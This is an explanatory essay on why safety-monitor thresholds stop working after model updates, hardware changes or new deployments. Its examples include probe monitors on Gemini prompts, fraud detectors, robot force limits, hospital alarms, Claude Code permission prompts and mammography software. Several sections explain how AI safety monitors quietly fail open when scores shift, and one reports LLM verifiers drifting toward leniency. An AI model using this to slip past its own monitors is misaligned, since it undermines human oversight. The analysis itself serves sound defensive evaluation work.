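# Why safety thresholds fail to transfer across hardware, models and deployments

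## What a safety threshold does, and how a new system changes it

A safety threshold is the value at which a measurement triggers a protective action. Smoke detectors have one, as do the force sensors on factory robots, the filters that screen prompts to a language model, and the tests that AI companies run on a new model before release. In all of these, a device or program computes a numerical score for each case it checks and compares it with the threshold. If the score is above the threshold, an alarm sounds, the software blocks a request, or a machine stops.

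Engineers choose a threshold by testing it on a particular system, such as one make of sensor, one robot arm, one version of a model or one population of users. When a factory later fits a heavier gripper or a developer releases a new model version, the threshold in the configuration file stays the same. Anyone who writes a standard, signs a supply contract or runs the monitor therefore needs to know whether one trigger value can work for every machine, model version and site. The answer depends on what quantity the threshold applies to, so it helps to follow one monitor from end to end.

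### From measurement to response

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks user prompts to Gemini, Google's language model, for requests to help with cyberattacks. The paper's findings informed the monitors that Google has since put into user-facing versions of Gemini.

The model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model then produces a long list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. The monitor takes the hidden states from a single layer near the middle. An activation probe, a small classifier trained on prompts labelled harmful or harmless, turns these hidden states into one number for the whole prompt. The simplest probe computes a value for each token and averages the values. Another version takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive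 tokens and keeps the highest. A final function converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system can run a mitigation instead of continuing with its answer.

A system can also use two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, prompts that score above the upper one trigger the alarm, and the uncertain ones in between go to a full language model for a second check. Kramár and colleagues found that this combination made fewer weighted errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

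A threshold can stay the same while everything that produces the score compared with it changes. New model weights produce different hidden states for the same prompt. Longer prompts also caused too many false alarms in one of the older probe designs in the study. A robot has a similar sequence, in which a torque sensor in a joint feeds software that estimates contact force, and a brake engages if the estimate exceeds a limit.

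### Error rates and base rates

To set a threshold, an operator can collect harmless cases, run them through the monitor and sort the scores. These cases are the calibration set. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule as a quantile. For a false-positive budget α, the threshold is

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of { s(x) : x in C },

where s(x) is the score of case x and C is the calibration set. With a 1% budget and 1,000 harmless cases, τ sits near the tenth-highest score.

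The false-positive rate is the fraction of harmless cases that score above τ. The true-positive rate is the fraction of hazardous cases that score above τ, and the rest are misses. Together, the two rates are the monitor's operating point. The quantile rule uses only harmless cases to set τ, so the operator chooses the false-positive rate but has to accept whatever true-positive rate results.

Looking at one rate alone can mislead. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) tested language models as verifiers that flag faulty reasoning. The models raised fewer false alarms on correct reasoning when their context included an earlier episode of auditing and repair. To check whether they had become better judges or merely more reluctant to flag anything, the experiments also covered 929 pieces of reasoning with known errors. No gain in discrimination survived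 statistical correction in any of the 15 comparisons. The threshold implicit in the models' behaviour had moved, although nobody had set it. The move did some good here, since about four in five of the original false alarms were fabrications.

Unlike the detection rate and the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are hazardous. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, tested a fraud detector on credit-card data with a base rate of 0.172%. The detector caught 83% of the frauds at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On a held-out set of 139,315 honest and 241 fraudulent transactions, those rates give roughly 140 false alarms and 200 true ones, so 59% of alarms are real. If there were a tenth as many frauds and the detector stayed at the same operating point,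 only about 12% of alarms would be real.

### Scores that look like probabilities

Many monitors produce scores between 0 and 1, which look like probabilities and sometimes are. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014), in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, call predictions well calibrated if events given a probability p happen about a fraction p of the time. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) writes the same condition as P(y = 1 | s(x) = τ) = τ for every τ between 0 and 1, where s(x) is the score for input x and y = 1 means that the event occurs.

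Setting an operating point is a separate task, and a monitor can pass one test while failing the other. In Berlin's fraud detector, a raw score of 0.0036 marked the top 1% of honest transactions, 0.0207 the top 0.1%, and 0.9993 the top 0.01%. Nearly the whole scale lies between the last two scores. An engineer who set the threshold at the midpoint, 0.5, would get a false-positive rate between 0.01% and 0.1%, and retraining could change that rate.

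Berlin deals with this by converting raw scores to a second scale on which each value has a fixed false-positive rate: 0.3 means 1%, 0.5 means 0.1% and 0.7 means 0.01%. The developer refits the conversion for every release on that release's harmless scores, so a customer can block at 0.1%, alert at 1% and escalate at 10% without changing those settings when the model changes. Berlin uses false-positive rates rather than probabilities because a probability depends on the base rate, so the same evidence makes fraud less likely in a population where fraud is rarer. The test used one dataset and one split, so it shows that the conversion is accurate on fresh data from one release, but it did not follow a detector through a series of retrainings.

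### Limits on harm, triggers and pass marks

The thresholds discussed so far are all score levels that trigger an action. Standards and company policies also use "threshold" for two other things, which behave differently when the system changes.

An outcome limit caps the harm itself. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), covers robots that work beside people without fences. It lists how hard a robot may clamp each part of the body, such as 140 newtons on the chest and 65 on the face. ISO/TS 15066, the international technical specification for such robots, adopted these values. The force limits are based on a review of 180 publications about injury, and the accompanying pressure limits are based on the pain thresholds of 100 volunteers. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes the two reference points as the moment when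 pressure becomes painful and the onset of injury, meaning swelling or a small bruise.

A worker's chest is the same whichever robot arm the factory buys, so the 140-newton limit can apply to all of them. But arms can differ in how hard they press. DGUV notes that the load on the body can change with new parts, a new program, or wear in joints and brakes, and includes load checks in its inspections. If a measurement exceeds the limit, the usual first remedy is to lower the force and speed settings in the robot's controller. Those settings are triggers on a score, and two arms may need different settings to stay under 140 newtons.

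Pass marks apply to a whole model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for instance by helping someone develop a biological weapon. Google cannot observe these levels directly, so it runs "early warning evaluations" and sets "alert thresholds", which may combine test results with expert judgement. An alert threshold should trigger early enough that the model does not reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google may adjust the threshold if progress speeds up, or if a model triggers it but turns out to be far from the critical level.

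So an alert threshold is also a proxy, but its false-positive rate is harder to estimate than a prompt filter's. A prompt filter processes many harmless prompts, so its operator can count the false alarms. A developer tests too few models to estimate the rate that way.

### How a new system acts on the scores

For a trigger on a score, the damage from a new system depends on how the scores change.

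The simplest change moves every score by the same amount, as a sensor with a wrong zero point would. This happens in software too. Varshney (2026) points out in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* that some methods of storing a model at lower numerical precision add constant offsets to its internal values.

Scores can also spread out or bunch together, as they would with a sensor of higher or lower gain. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, combine the two effects in a simple model:

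new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀.

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same quantities afterwards.

The tail of the harmless cases' scores can change shape while the mean and standard deviation hardly move. A threshold set to allow 1% false alarms depends entirely on the highest-scoring 1% of harmless cases. A small new group of odd but harmless inputs, such as very long documents, could therefore double or triple the false alarms.

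Finally, hazardous cases may stop ranking above harmless ones. The monitor has then lost the information it needs to tell them apart.

A new threshold can restore the false-positive rate after the harmless scores shift or their spread or tail changes. Whatever the new distribution's shape, the operator can run harmless cases through the changed system and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. But a new threshold can't restore the system's ability to rank hazardous cases above harmless ones. If their scores overlap, any threshold within the overlap will miss some hazards, stop some harmless cases, or both.

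### The arithmetic with bell curves

Suppose the harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One per cent of such a curve lies above 2.33, so 2.33 is the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. If a new system moves the mean to m and the standard deviation to s while the threshold stays frozen, the false-positive rate becomes

1 − Φ((2.33 − m) / s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Shire and Kim use the same tail formula to estimate, without new labels, how far an update has moved a monitor's false-positive rate.

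To measure detection as well, we assume the hazardous scores form a second bell curve of the same width, centred on 2. The table shows the results of several changes. Its fourth column gives AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

| Change to the scores | False-positive rate, frozen threshold | True-positive rate, frozen threshold | AUROC | True-positive rate after resetting the threshold |
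|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 | 37% |
| All rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 57% | 0.92 | 37% |
| All rise by 1 | 9.2% | 75% | 0.92 | 37% |
| All fall by 0.5 | 0.24% | 20% | 0.92 | 37% |
| All spread out by a factor of 1.2 | 2.6% | 52% | 0.92 | 37% |
| 2% of harmless cases now score 3 | 3.0% | 37% | 0.91 | 16% |
| Hazardous cases alone fall by 1 | 1.0% | 9.2% | 0.76 | 9.2% |

A small rise of half a standard deviation would leave the old and new bell curves overlapping over most of their width, but it increases the number of harmless cases the monitor stops from 100 to about 340 in 10,000. A rise of a full standard deviation increases it to 920. Monitors that flag far more harmless cases than intended fail closed, and their users will complain. A fall of half a standard deviation makes the monitor fail open. Detection falls from 37% to 20%, even though the drop in false alarms to 24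 in 10,000 looks like an improvement.

Stricter thresholds are more fragile. The same half-point rise multiplies the false-positive rate by about 2.5 for an original target of 5%, by 3.4 for 1%, and by nearly 5 for 0.1%. The bell curve thins out faster further from its centre, so a stricter threshold has more cases just below it for each case above it.

The row with the odd 2% shows a limit of resetting the threshold. Adding this group raises the average score by only 0.06 but triples the false alarms. To get back within the 1% budget, the operator has to raise the threshold above the whole group's scores, to just over 3, and detection drops to 16%. Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the old detection rate, and Shire and Kim make the same point about real updates.

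Real scores rarely fit a bell curve this closely. In eight of the nine cases where Shire and Kim checked the upper end of the harmless scores, the tail was heavier than a bell curve's. The figures in the table show roughly how large the effect is, but they would be poor forecasts for a particular monitor.

### Why AUROC does not reveal a moved operating point

Researchers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, which is how often a hazardous case scores higher than a harmless one across all pairs of the two. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

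Adding the same amount to every score raises both scores in each pair, so whichever was higher stays higher and the count does not change. Multiplying every score by 1.2 also leaves the count unchanged. But the threshold stays fixed, so some cases cross it. This is why five rows of the table share an AUROC of 0.92 while their false-positive rates run from 0.24% to 9.2%. Real updates can produce the same pattern. In the largest rise in false-positive rate that Shire and Kim measured, the rate went from 1% to 15% while AUROC moved by less than 0.006.

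Even when the system hasn't changed, AUROC only roughly indicates performance at a given threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* proves that, for scores calibrated as probabilities, AUROC equals an average of accuracy over many thresholds, each with its own mix of hazardous and harmless cases, but a working monitor uses only one threshold. Much of the average also comes from false-positive rates that no operator would accept, an objection that Tehabsim and colleagues take from earlier security research. Before any update, one of Shire and Kim's probes had an AUROC of 0.917 and caught 40% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, a result close to the first row of the table.

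AUROC does fall when scores rank examples less accurately. Varshney used artificial scores to compare this failure with a shift in the scores. Shifting every score left AUROC unchanged but cut accuracy at the frozen threshold from 0.735 to 0.550, close to guessing. A new threshold recovered 91% of the loss. Weakening the signal relative to the noise lowered AUROC by up to 0.13, and a new threshold then recovered only 17% to 37% of the loss. Because the scores were artificial, the experiment shows what each statistic can detect but not how often either failure occurs in practice.

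Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) reported a more extreme loss in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model, and added random noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. AUROC fell from 85% to 50%. The classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator monitoring confidence would have had little warning.

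The amount of noise this took is less clear. The paper equates it with a rotation of about one degree, but noise of the stated size in each of roughly 900 coordinates would add up to a rotation closer to thirty degrees. The researchers also caution that real updates may drift differently. The experiment is good evidence that confidence can persist after ranking is lost, but it only weakly supports the claim that ordinary updates cause that loss.

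To tell a shift from a weakened signal, Varshney recommends running the same inputs through the old and new systems and regressing the new scores on the old. A constant offset points to a shift that a new threshold can fix. The inputs need to include labelled hazardous cases, because harmless ones alone would not reveal a loss of detection. In the last row of the table, the harmless scores have not changed, so an operator who re-measured only the false-positive rate would find the intended 1% even though detection had fallen from 37% to 9%.

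## Trading false alarms against missed hazards

Two sites running the same monitor can need different thresholds even if the score distributions for harmless and hazardous cases are the same at both. Hazards may be rarer at one site, or a false alarm may do more harm there. HIV blood tests, for example, measure optical density and count a sample as positive if it exceeds the manufacturer's threshold. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) recount in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* that these thresholds were set for screening donated blood and stayed the same when clinics began to use the tests to diagnose people. A false positive in screening wastes a pint of blood, but in diagnosis it means further tests for a healthy person. The thresholds also stayed the same across groups in which the number of people carrying the virus ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000.

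### A threshold from costs

Suppose the evidence in one case gives a probability p that it is hazardous. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. An alarm is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Silence has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a slightly more general form of this rule. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, so the operator should stop the machine at a 1% chance of a hazard, even though the case is almost certainly harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment although it is probably legitimate. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. If it approves the payment, it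 earns 2% when the payment is honest and loses the whole amount when it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%.

The base rate does not appear in this formula because it is already inside p. To bring it out, let π be the base rate and let L be the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more often a hazardous case produces this evidence than a harmless one does. By Bayes' rule, p/(1 − p) = L × π/(1 − π), and the rule becomes: alarm when

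L > ((1 − π)/π) × (C_FP/C_FN).

Swets and colleagues credit this form to a 1954 paper on detecting electronic signals. If a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 99 × 1/99 = 1 at a base rate of 1%. At a base rate of 0.1%, it is 999 × 1/99, or about 10, so the evidence must be about ten times as strong to justify an alarm.

These ratios can be converted to thresholds using the earlier bell curves, in which harmless scores centre on 0 and hazardous scores on 2. A likelihood ratio of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 1.00, and a ratio of 10 to about 2.16. The table gives a false alarm a weight of 1 and a miss a weight of 99.

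| | Threshold 1.00 | Threshold 2.16 | No monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 16% | 1.6% | 0% |
| True-positive rate | 84% | 44% | 0% |
| Cost per 10,000 cases, base rate 1% | 3,140 | 5,720 | 9,900 |
| Cost per 10,000 cases, base rate 0.1% | 1,740 | 710 | 990 |

Each threshold is the best for its own site and a poor one for the other. Where hazards are rare, using the lower threshold is even worse than having no monitor. For the HIV tests, Swets and colleagues calculate that the best cut-off on the likelihood ratio would range from about 3,000 to nearly 1 across the groups tested, if a given error did the same harm in every group.

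So a contract could in principle fix one probability, such as 1%, for every site with the same costs, but not the raw score that corresponds to it. The rule also requires calibrated probabilities, as *To do or not to do* (2021) notes. Elkan shows how to convert probabilities that are right for one population when only the base rate changes. The operator multiplies the odds of a hazard by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old. A case with a 50% probability of hazard at a base rate of 1% has a 9% probability at 0.1%. The conversion assumes that hazardous cases look the same in both populations, and that harmless ones do too.

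An operator without trustworthy probabilities can instead choose a threshold by trial and error. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes how to do this: add up the penalties for all errors at each candidate threshold on a validation set, and keep the threshold with the lowest total. That threshold depends on the validation set's mix of cases, so it can't be expected to transfer to a deployment with a different base rate.

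### Capping one kind of error

Often nobody can say how much harm a miss would do, or the people affected disagree. The Neyman-Pearson rule works without that estimate. The operator caps the false-positive rate and then catches as many hazards as possible within the cap. The quantile rule from the previous section is the simplest version, but it does not reliably stay within the cap. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested it on 1,000 simulated datasets, with the same pair of bell curves as in the table and a 5% cap. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had an actual false-positive rate below 5%. Their correction sets the threshold at a somewhat higher score from the harmless examples, so that the chance of exceeding the cap stays below a level the operator chooses.

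This rule suits a team with a fixed number of reviewers. If 10,000 harmless prompts arrive each day, a 1% cap allows about 100 needless reviews, regardless of the cost of a miss. The cost rule has no such limit because its threshold depends only on costs. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) describes this problem and adapts the threshold to the resources available.

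A cap on the false-positive rate still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. On the bell curves, a 1% false-positive rate is the best choice at a base rate of 1% only if a miss is about 7 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 0.1%, a miss would have to be about 70 times as bad. Two sites with these different base rates that both adopt a 1% cap are therefore weighting misses very differently, probably without noticing.

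For severe harms, the operator can instead cap the misses and accept the false alarms that follow. Tong and colleagues give the example of cancer diagnosis, where telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy does far more damage than a false alarm. On the bell curves, a 5% cap on misses produces a false-positive rate of 36%, and a 1% cap produces 63%. Setting the threshold also requires a sample of hazardous cases, and there may be very few for catastrophic harms.

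Buyers sometimes limit missed hazards without considering false alarms. According to Swets and colleagues, buyers of aircraft cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high true-positive rate without mentioning false positives, and manufacturers accepted this.

Capping both errors is possible only if the scores separate the groups well enough or if some cases can go undecided. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) uses two thresholds and refers cases that score between them for further assessment. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, a conventional rule with a 25% cap on one error left the other well above 25%. The two-threshold method keeps both at or below 25% with high probability. This guarantee covers only the cases that receive a decision, so the number of referrals matters. To hold both errors to 5% on the bell curves, an operator would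 have to refer about 44% of all cases.

### How many alarms are real, and how often they come

The share of alarms that are real depends on the base rate of hazards. If 1 case in 1,000 is hazardous, a monitor that detects 90% of hazards with a 1% false-positive rate raises 90 true alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 cases, so about 8% of its alarms are real. If 1 case in 10 is hazardous, the same monitor raises 9,000 true alarms and 900 false ones, so 91% are real. Operators would learn to distrust this monitor where hazards are rare, even though they would trust it where hazards are common.

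Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the harder case of a small computer network with a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate for a detector of plastic explosives in luggage that caught 95% of explosives with a 5% false-positive rate. In routine use, it would have raised 5 million false alarms for each true one.

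A second test reduces false alarms, but most of the remaining positives can still be false. Swets and colleagues report that when a company screens its employees for HIV and about 3 in 1,000 are infected, a person who tests positive on both the screening and confirmatory tests has only a 13% chance of carrying the virus.

A false-positive rate also needs a unit, such as per check or per hour. At a rate of 0.1% per check, a robot monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour and raises an average of 36 false alarms. If the checks were independent, a 30-second task would have a 26% chance of at least one. Consecutive checks are usually similar, so false alarms tend to come in bursts and interrupt fewer tasks than they would under independence, but an average of 36 checks an hour still raise a false alarm. A sensor that checks 100 times a second would increase that to 360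 with the same threshold and the same rate per check. To average one false alarm per eight-hour shift at ten checks a second, the monitor would need a rate of about 0.00035% per check.

### What people do when most alarms are false

The best measurements of how people respond to alarms come from hospitals. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) video-recorded 36 nurses for 210 hours in patients' rooms at a children's hospital. Reviewers classed an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 13% were actionable in intensive care and 1% on the general ward.

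The researchers then took each potentially critical alarm that sounded while no clinician was in the room and compared the nurse's response time with the number of nonactionable alarms for the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
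| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Response times at least doubled from the quietest group to the noisiest. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or how ill patients were, so some of the delay may have occurred because nurses were busy, not because they distrusted the monitor. The difference between the two noisier groups could also be due to chance.

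Many of these alarms came from accurate measurements. In intensive care, 95% of the heart-rate alarms were based on a correct reading, so a better sensor would have removed few of them. Only 1% of them were actionable. The monitors came with four preset profiles, three for children by age and one for adults, and a nurse needed a physician's order to change the limits. Fitting the limits to each patient might have removed many of the heart-rate alarms.

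*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a larger follow-up from the same hospital, covered 11,745 alarms. Nurses took 10.4 minutes or more to respond to half of them, but HealthDay reports that they reached the 50 critical ones in about a minute on average. They evidently had other clues to which alarms mattered, such as the type of alarm. An operator whose monitor gives the same signal for every hazard has fewer clues. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* adds that response times rose by 15% with every hour of a shift, and that the researchers suspected years of exposure might matter more than exposure in the previous two hours. Axelsson, drawing on studies of power stations and other industrial plants, had expected most operators to lose all faith in a device once half its alarms were false. These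 nurses kept responding even though far more than half of their alarms were false, but they responded more slowly.

Software developers face a similar stream of requests when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks them to approve each command before running it. This is in effect a monitor with a very low threshold. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. But according to a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, testers in an Anthropic experiment who reviewed prompts by hand caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic makes the classifier and has an interest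 in the comparison, but the decline within a session concerns only the human reviewers.

### Whether a very cautious threshold is always safe

One response to this uncertainty is to use a single, very cautious threshold everywhere, because a needless stop is a nuisance while a miss can kill someone. The cost rule supports this in some cases. At a base rate of 0.1%, the best threshold falls from 2.16 when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm to about 1.00 when it is 1,000 times as bad. At the lower ratio, a threshold of 1.00 was worse than having no monitor. Caution is also easier to defend when a machine can stop without putting anyone at risk and no person has to judge the alarm.

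The argument fails when it ignores the harm false alarms do. Swets and colleagues note that a single aircraft circling a busy airport after a wind-shear warning can strain air-traffic control for hours. False alarms are also a problem when inspectors look for cracks in aircraft wings. A missed crack endangers everyone on board, which favours a low threshold, but cracks are so rare that even a moderately strict threshold can ground an unworkable number of sound aircraft.

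Frequent false alarms may also make operators less likely to act on real ones. In the table of costs, moving the threshold from 2.16 to 1.00 raises detection from 44% to 84% but makes false alarms ten times as frequent. If operators then become half as likely to act on a real alarm, the benefit is lost. The hospital studies measured how late staff responded, not whether they ignored alarms, so they don't establish whether the drop would be that large. In the Claude Code experiment, the share of dangerous commands blocked fell by more than half within one session.

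People can also switch a monitor off, which reduces its true-positive rate to zero. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found that intensive-care nurses responded ineffectively to 61% of alarms, a category that includes silencing or deactivating them without finding the cause. After the nurses received a manual, the figure was still 53%. Claude Code has a setting that disables every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists it among the ways users escape constant approvals, but calls it unsafe in most situations. Swets and colleagues report that in the years before 2000, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered a shutdown of collision-warning devices on airliners because they badly distracted pilots and controllers.

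An operator can lower the threshold more safely by making each alarm less disruptive. A first alarm might slow the robot instead of stopping it, or send a prompt to a second model, as in Google's two-threshold monitor. If a false alarm then causes a tenth as much disruption, the best threshold at a base rate of 0.1% falls from 2.16 to about 1.00, and the first stage detects 84% of hazards instead of 44%. The gain holds only if the second check rarely clears a real hazard.

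## Changes of sensor and computing hardware

New equipment can change the scores even if the cases and the consequences of errors stay the same. Some of the best measurements of this effect come from breast screening, because hospitals run the same software on X-ray machines from several makers and later learn which women had cancer. The software scores mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and flags the suspicious ones. After a false alarm, a healthy woman may be called back for more tests (a recall), while a missed cancer goes on growing.

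### How the machine alters the picture

A mammogram's appearance depends on the machine and its settings as well as the breast. Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, explain that the X-ray tube's voltage, metal target and filter determine the energy of the beam, and so the contrast between tissues. The detector and the grid that some machines use to block scattered X-rays both affect how sharp and noisy the image is. A higher dose reduces noise but exposes the patient to more radiation.

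The machine's software then corrects the raw image for faulty detector elements, compresses its very wide range of brightness into one the eye can use, and may sharpen it or smooth out noise. These steps can affect the features that separate harmless lumps from dangerous ones. A cyst usually has a sharp edge and a tumour a fuzzy or spiky one, and Goldring and colleagues note that sharpening or blurring can make the two look more alike. The same lump could therefore get a different score on a different machine.

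Images also differ in style between makers of mammography machines. Among the four makers in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023), Hologic's images emphasise sharp features most and Siemens's emphasise soft ones. Some scoring programs are designed to remove such differences before scoring an image. Transpara, the product tested in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), begins by normalising the brightness of each image, but that would not by itself remove a difference in sharpness.

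### One cut-off on three machines

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested one commercial program, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The program gives each mammogram a score of up to 100. The images came from three models of mammography machine at six sites, and 130 of the women had cancer. Radiologists had found 115 of these cancers at screening, and the other 15 were found within a year.

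The researchers chose the cut-off that maximised the sum of the true-positive rate and the share of healthy women not flagged. This rule gives a percentage point of missed cancers the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. In this study, one point is 1.3 cancers or about 225 healthy women, so the rule in effect gives a missed cancer about 170 times the weight of a false alarm. The best cut-off for all the machines together was 23. The researchers then repeated the calculation for each machine.

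| | Siemens Inspiration | Philips L50 | GE Pristina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
| Women with cancer | 74 | 35 | 21 |
| Median score, all mammograms | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 28 | 74 |
| Flagged at the common cut-off of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Cancers flagged at 23 | 67 (90.5%) | 23 (65.7%) | 19 (90.5%) |
| Machine's own best cut-off | 37 | 16 | 30 |
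| Flagged at its own cut-off | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Cancers flagged at its own cut-off | 65 (87.8%) | 27 (77.1%) | 19 (90.5%) |

At the common cut-off, the program failed open on the Philips machine, missing a third of the cancers. It also produced the fewest flags there, so a manager who looked only at workload would have thought this the best of the three machines. Scores were also not comparable across machines. A score of 28 was typical of a cancer on the Philips machine, but on the Siemens machine more than three-quarters of the cancers found at screening scored higher.

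Each machine screened different women, which could explain part of the gap. But after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density, family history, earlier surgery and whether it was a first screening, the average Philips score was still about 10 points below the others. The study had thousands of mammograms from each machine, so the scores were almost certainly on different scales.

The gain from separate cut-offs is less certain. They reduced the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, or about 1,300 fewer women, and a drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the number of cancers flagged rose only from 109 to 111, which could easily be chance. The researchers also chose and tested the cut-offs on the same women, because they had too few cancers to split the data, and this tends to make the result look better than it is. On the GE machine, for example, raising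 the cut-off from 23 to 30 lost no cancers, but only because none of the 21 cancers happened to score between those values. A larger sample would probably include some that did.

Detection on the Philips machine stayed poor even with its own cut-off. The program missed 8 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips images, compared with 6 of 82 on the other two machines. Blum and colleagues suspect that it was trained on too few Philips images. According to an executive at its maker, iCAD, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The company had nevertheless licensed the program for all three machines in the study.

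If the scores rank cancers less well on this machine, a new threshold can't fix that, and the researchers raise the option of not using the program there. But the evidence that the scores rank cancers less well is weaker than the evidence that they are on a different scale. The gap between machines is smaller when the cancers that radiologists missed are included, with the program missing 8 of 35 on the Philips machine and 11 of 95 on the others. The comparison with radiologists also favours the radiologists, since most of the cancers in the data are there because radiologists found them.

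### A software upgrade on the same machines

An evaluation in north-east Scotland came closer to an experiment, because the mammography machines changed while the scoring software stayed the same. *Adoption, orchestration, and deployment of artificial intelligence within the National Health Service* describes how NHS Grampian, the regional health service, worked with the University of Aberdeen and Kheiron Medical Technologies to run Kheiron's program, Mia, on past mammograms. All the images came from five machines of one model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions.

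At Kheiron's preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of 45,444 women, compared with the 5.4% recalled by the first human reader. Mia ranked the images well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but the threshold was far too low for these machines. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on several other machine models, including the Hologic Lorad Selenia, the predecessor of the one used here.

The company then used a separate set of about 16,000 screenings to choose a local threshold, which exposed a second problem. On four of the machines, Mia's recall rate jumped on dates that differed between machines but coincided with upgrades to each mammography machine's own software. Mia recalled 8.3% to 13.2% of women a month before the upgrades and 23.8% to 38.6% afterwards, roughly a threefold rise. The first human reader recalled 3.8% to 6.9% before and 2.5% to 7.9% afterwards. A sudden change in the women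 screened is an unlikely cause, because it would probably have affected the human readers too and would have had to reach each machine on the day of its upgrade.

Kheiron eventually set two thresholds for the same model of machine, 0.2712 for before the upgrade and 0.4319 for after it. Using both reduced the recall rate to 13.0%. This figure is more trustworthy than the Swiss ones because the thresholds were set on data from women who were not in the test. Mia flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening, down from 298, but recalled about 16,000 fewer women. The program was still useful despite its badly wrong first threshold. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), a later live study of Mia in Grampian, found that the main way of combining it with human readers detected 10.4% more cancers than routine double reading without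 recalling more women.

The upgrade's effect on the images is less clear. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) report in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* that it changed the images' sharpness in a way that people could hardly see. They identify the upgrade as Hologic version 1.10.0.412, which gave thinner breasts a higher X-ray dose and offered options to tone down the white line at the skin's edge and to mask implants. The Scottish evaluation recorded an upgrade from version 1.7 to 1.8, so it is uncertain whether both describe the same upgrade. Neither study tested which of the changes affected the scores.

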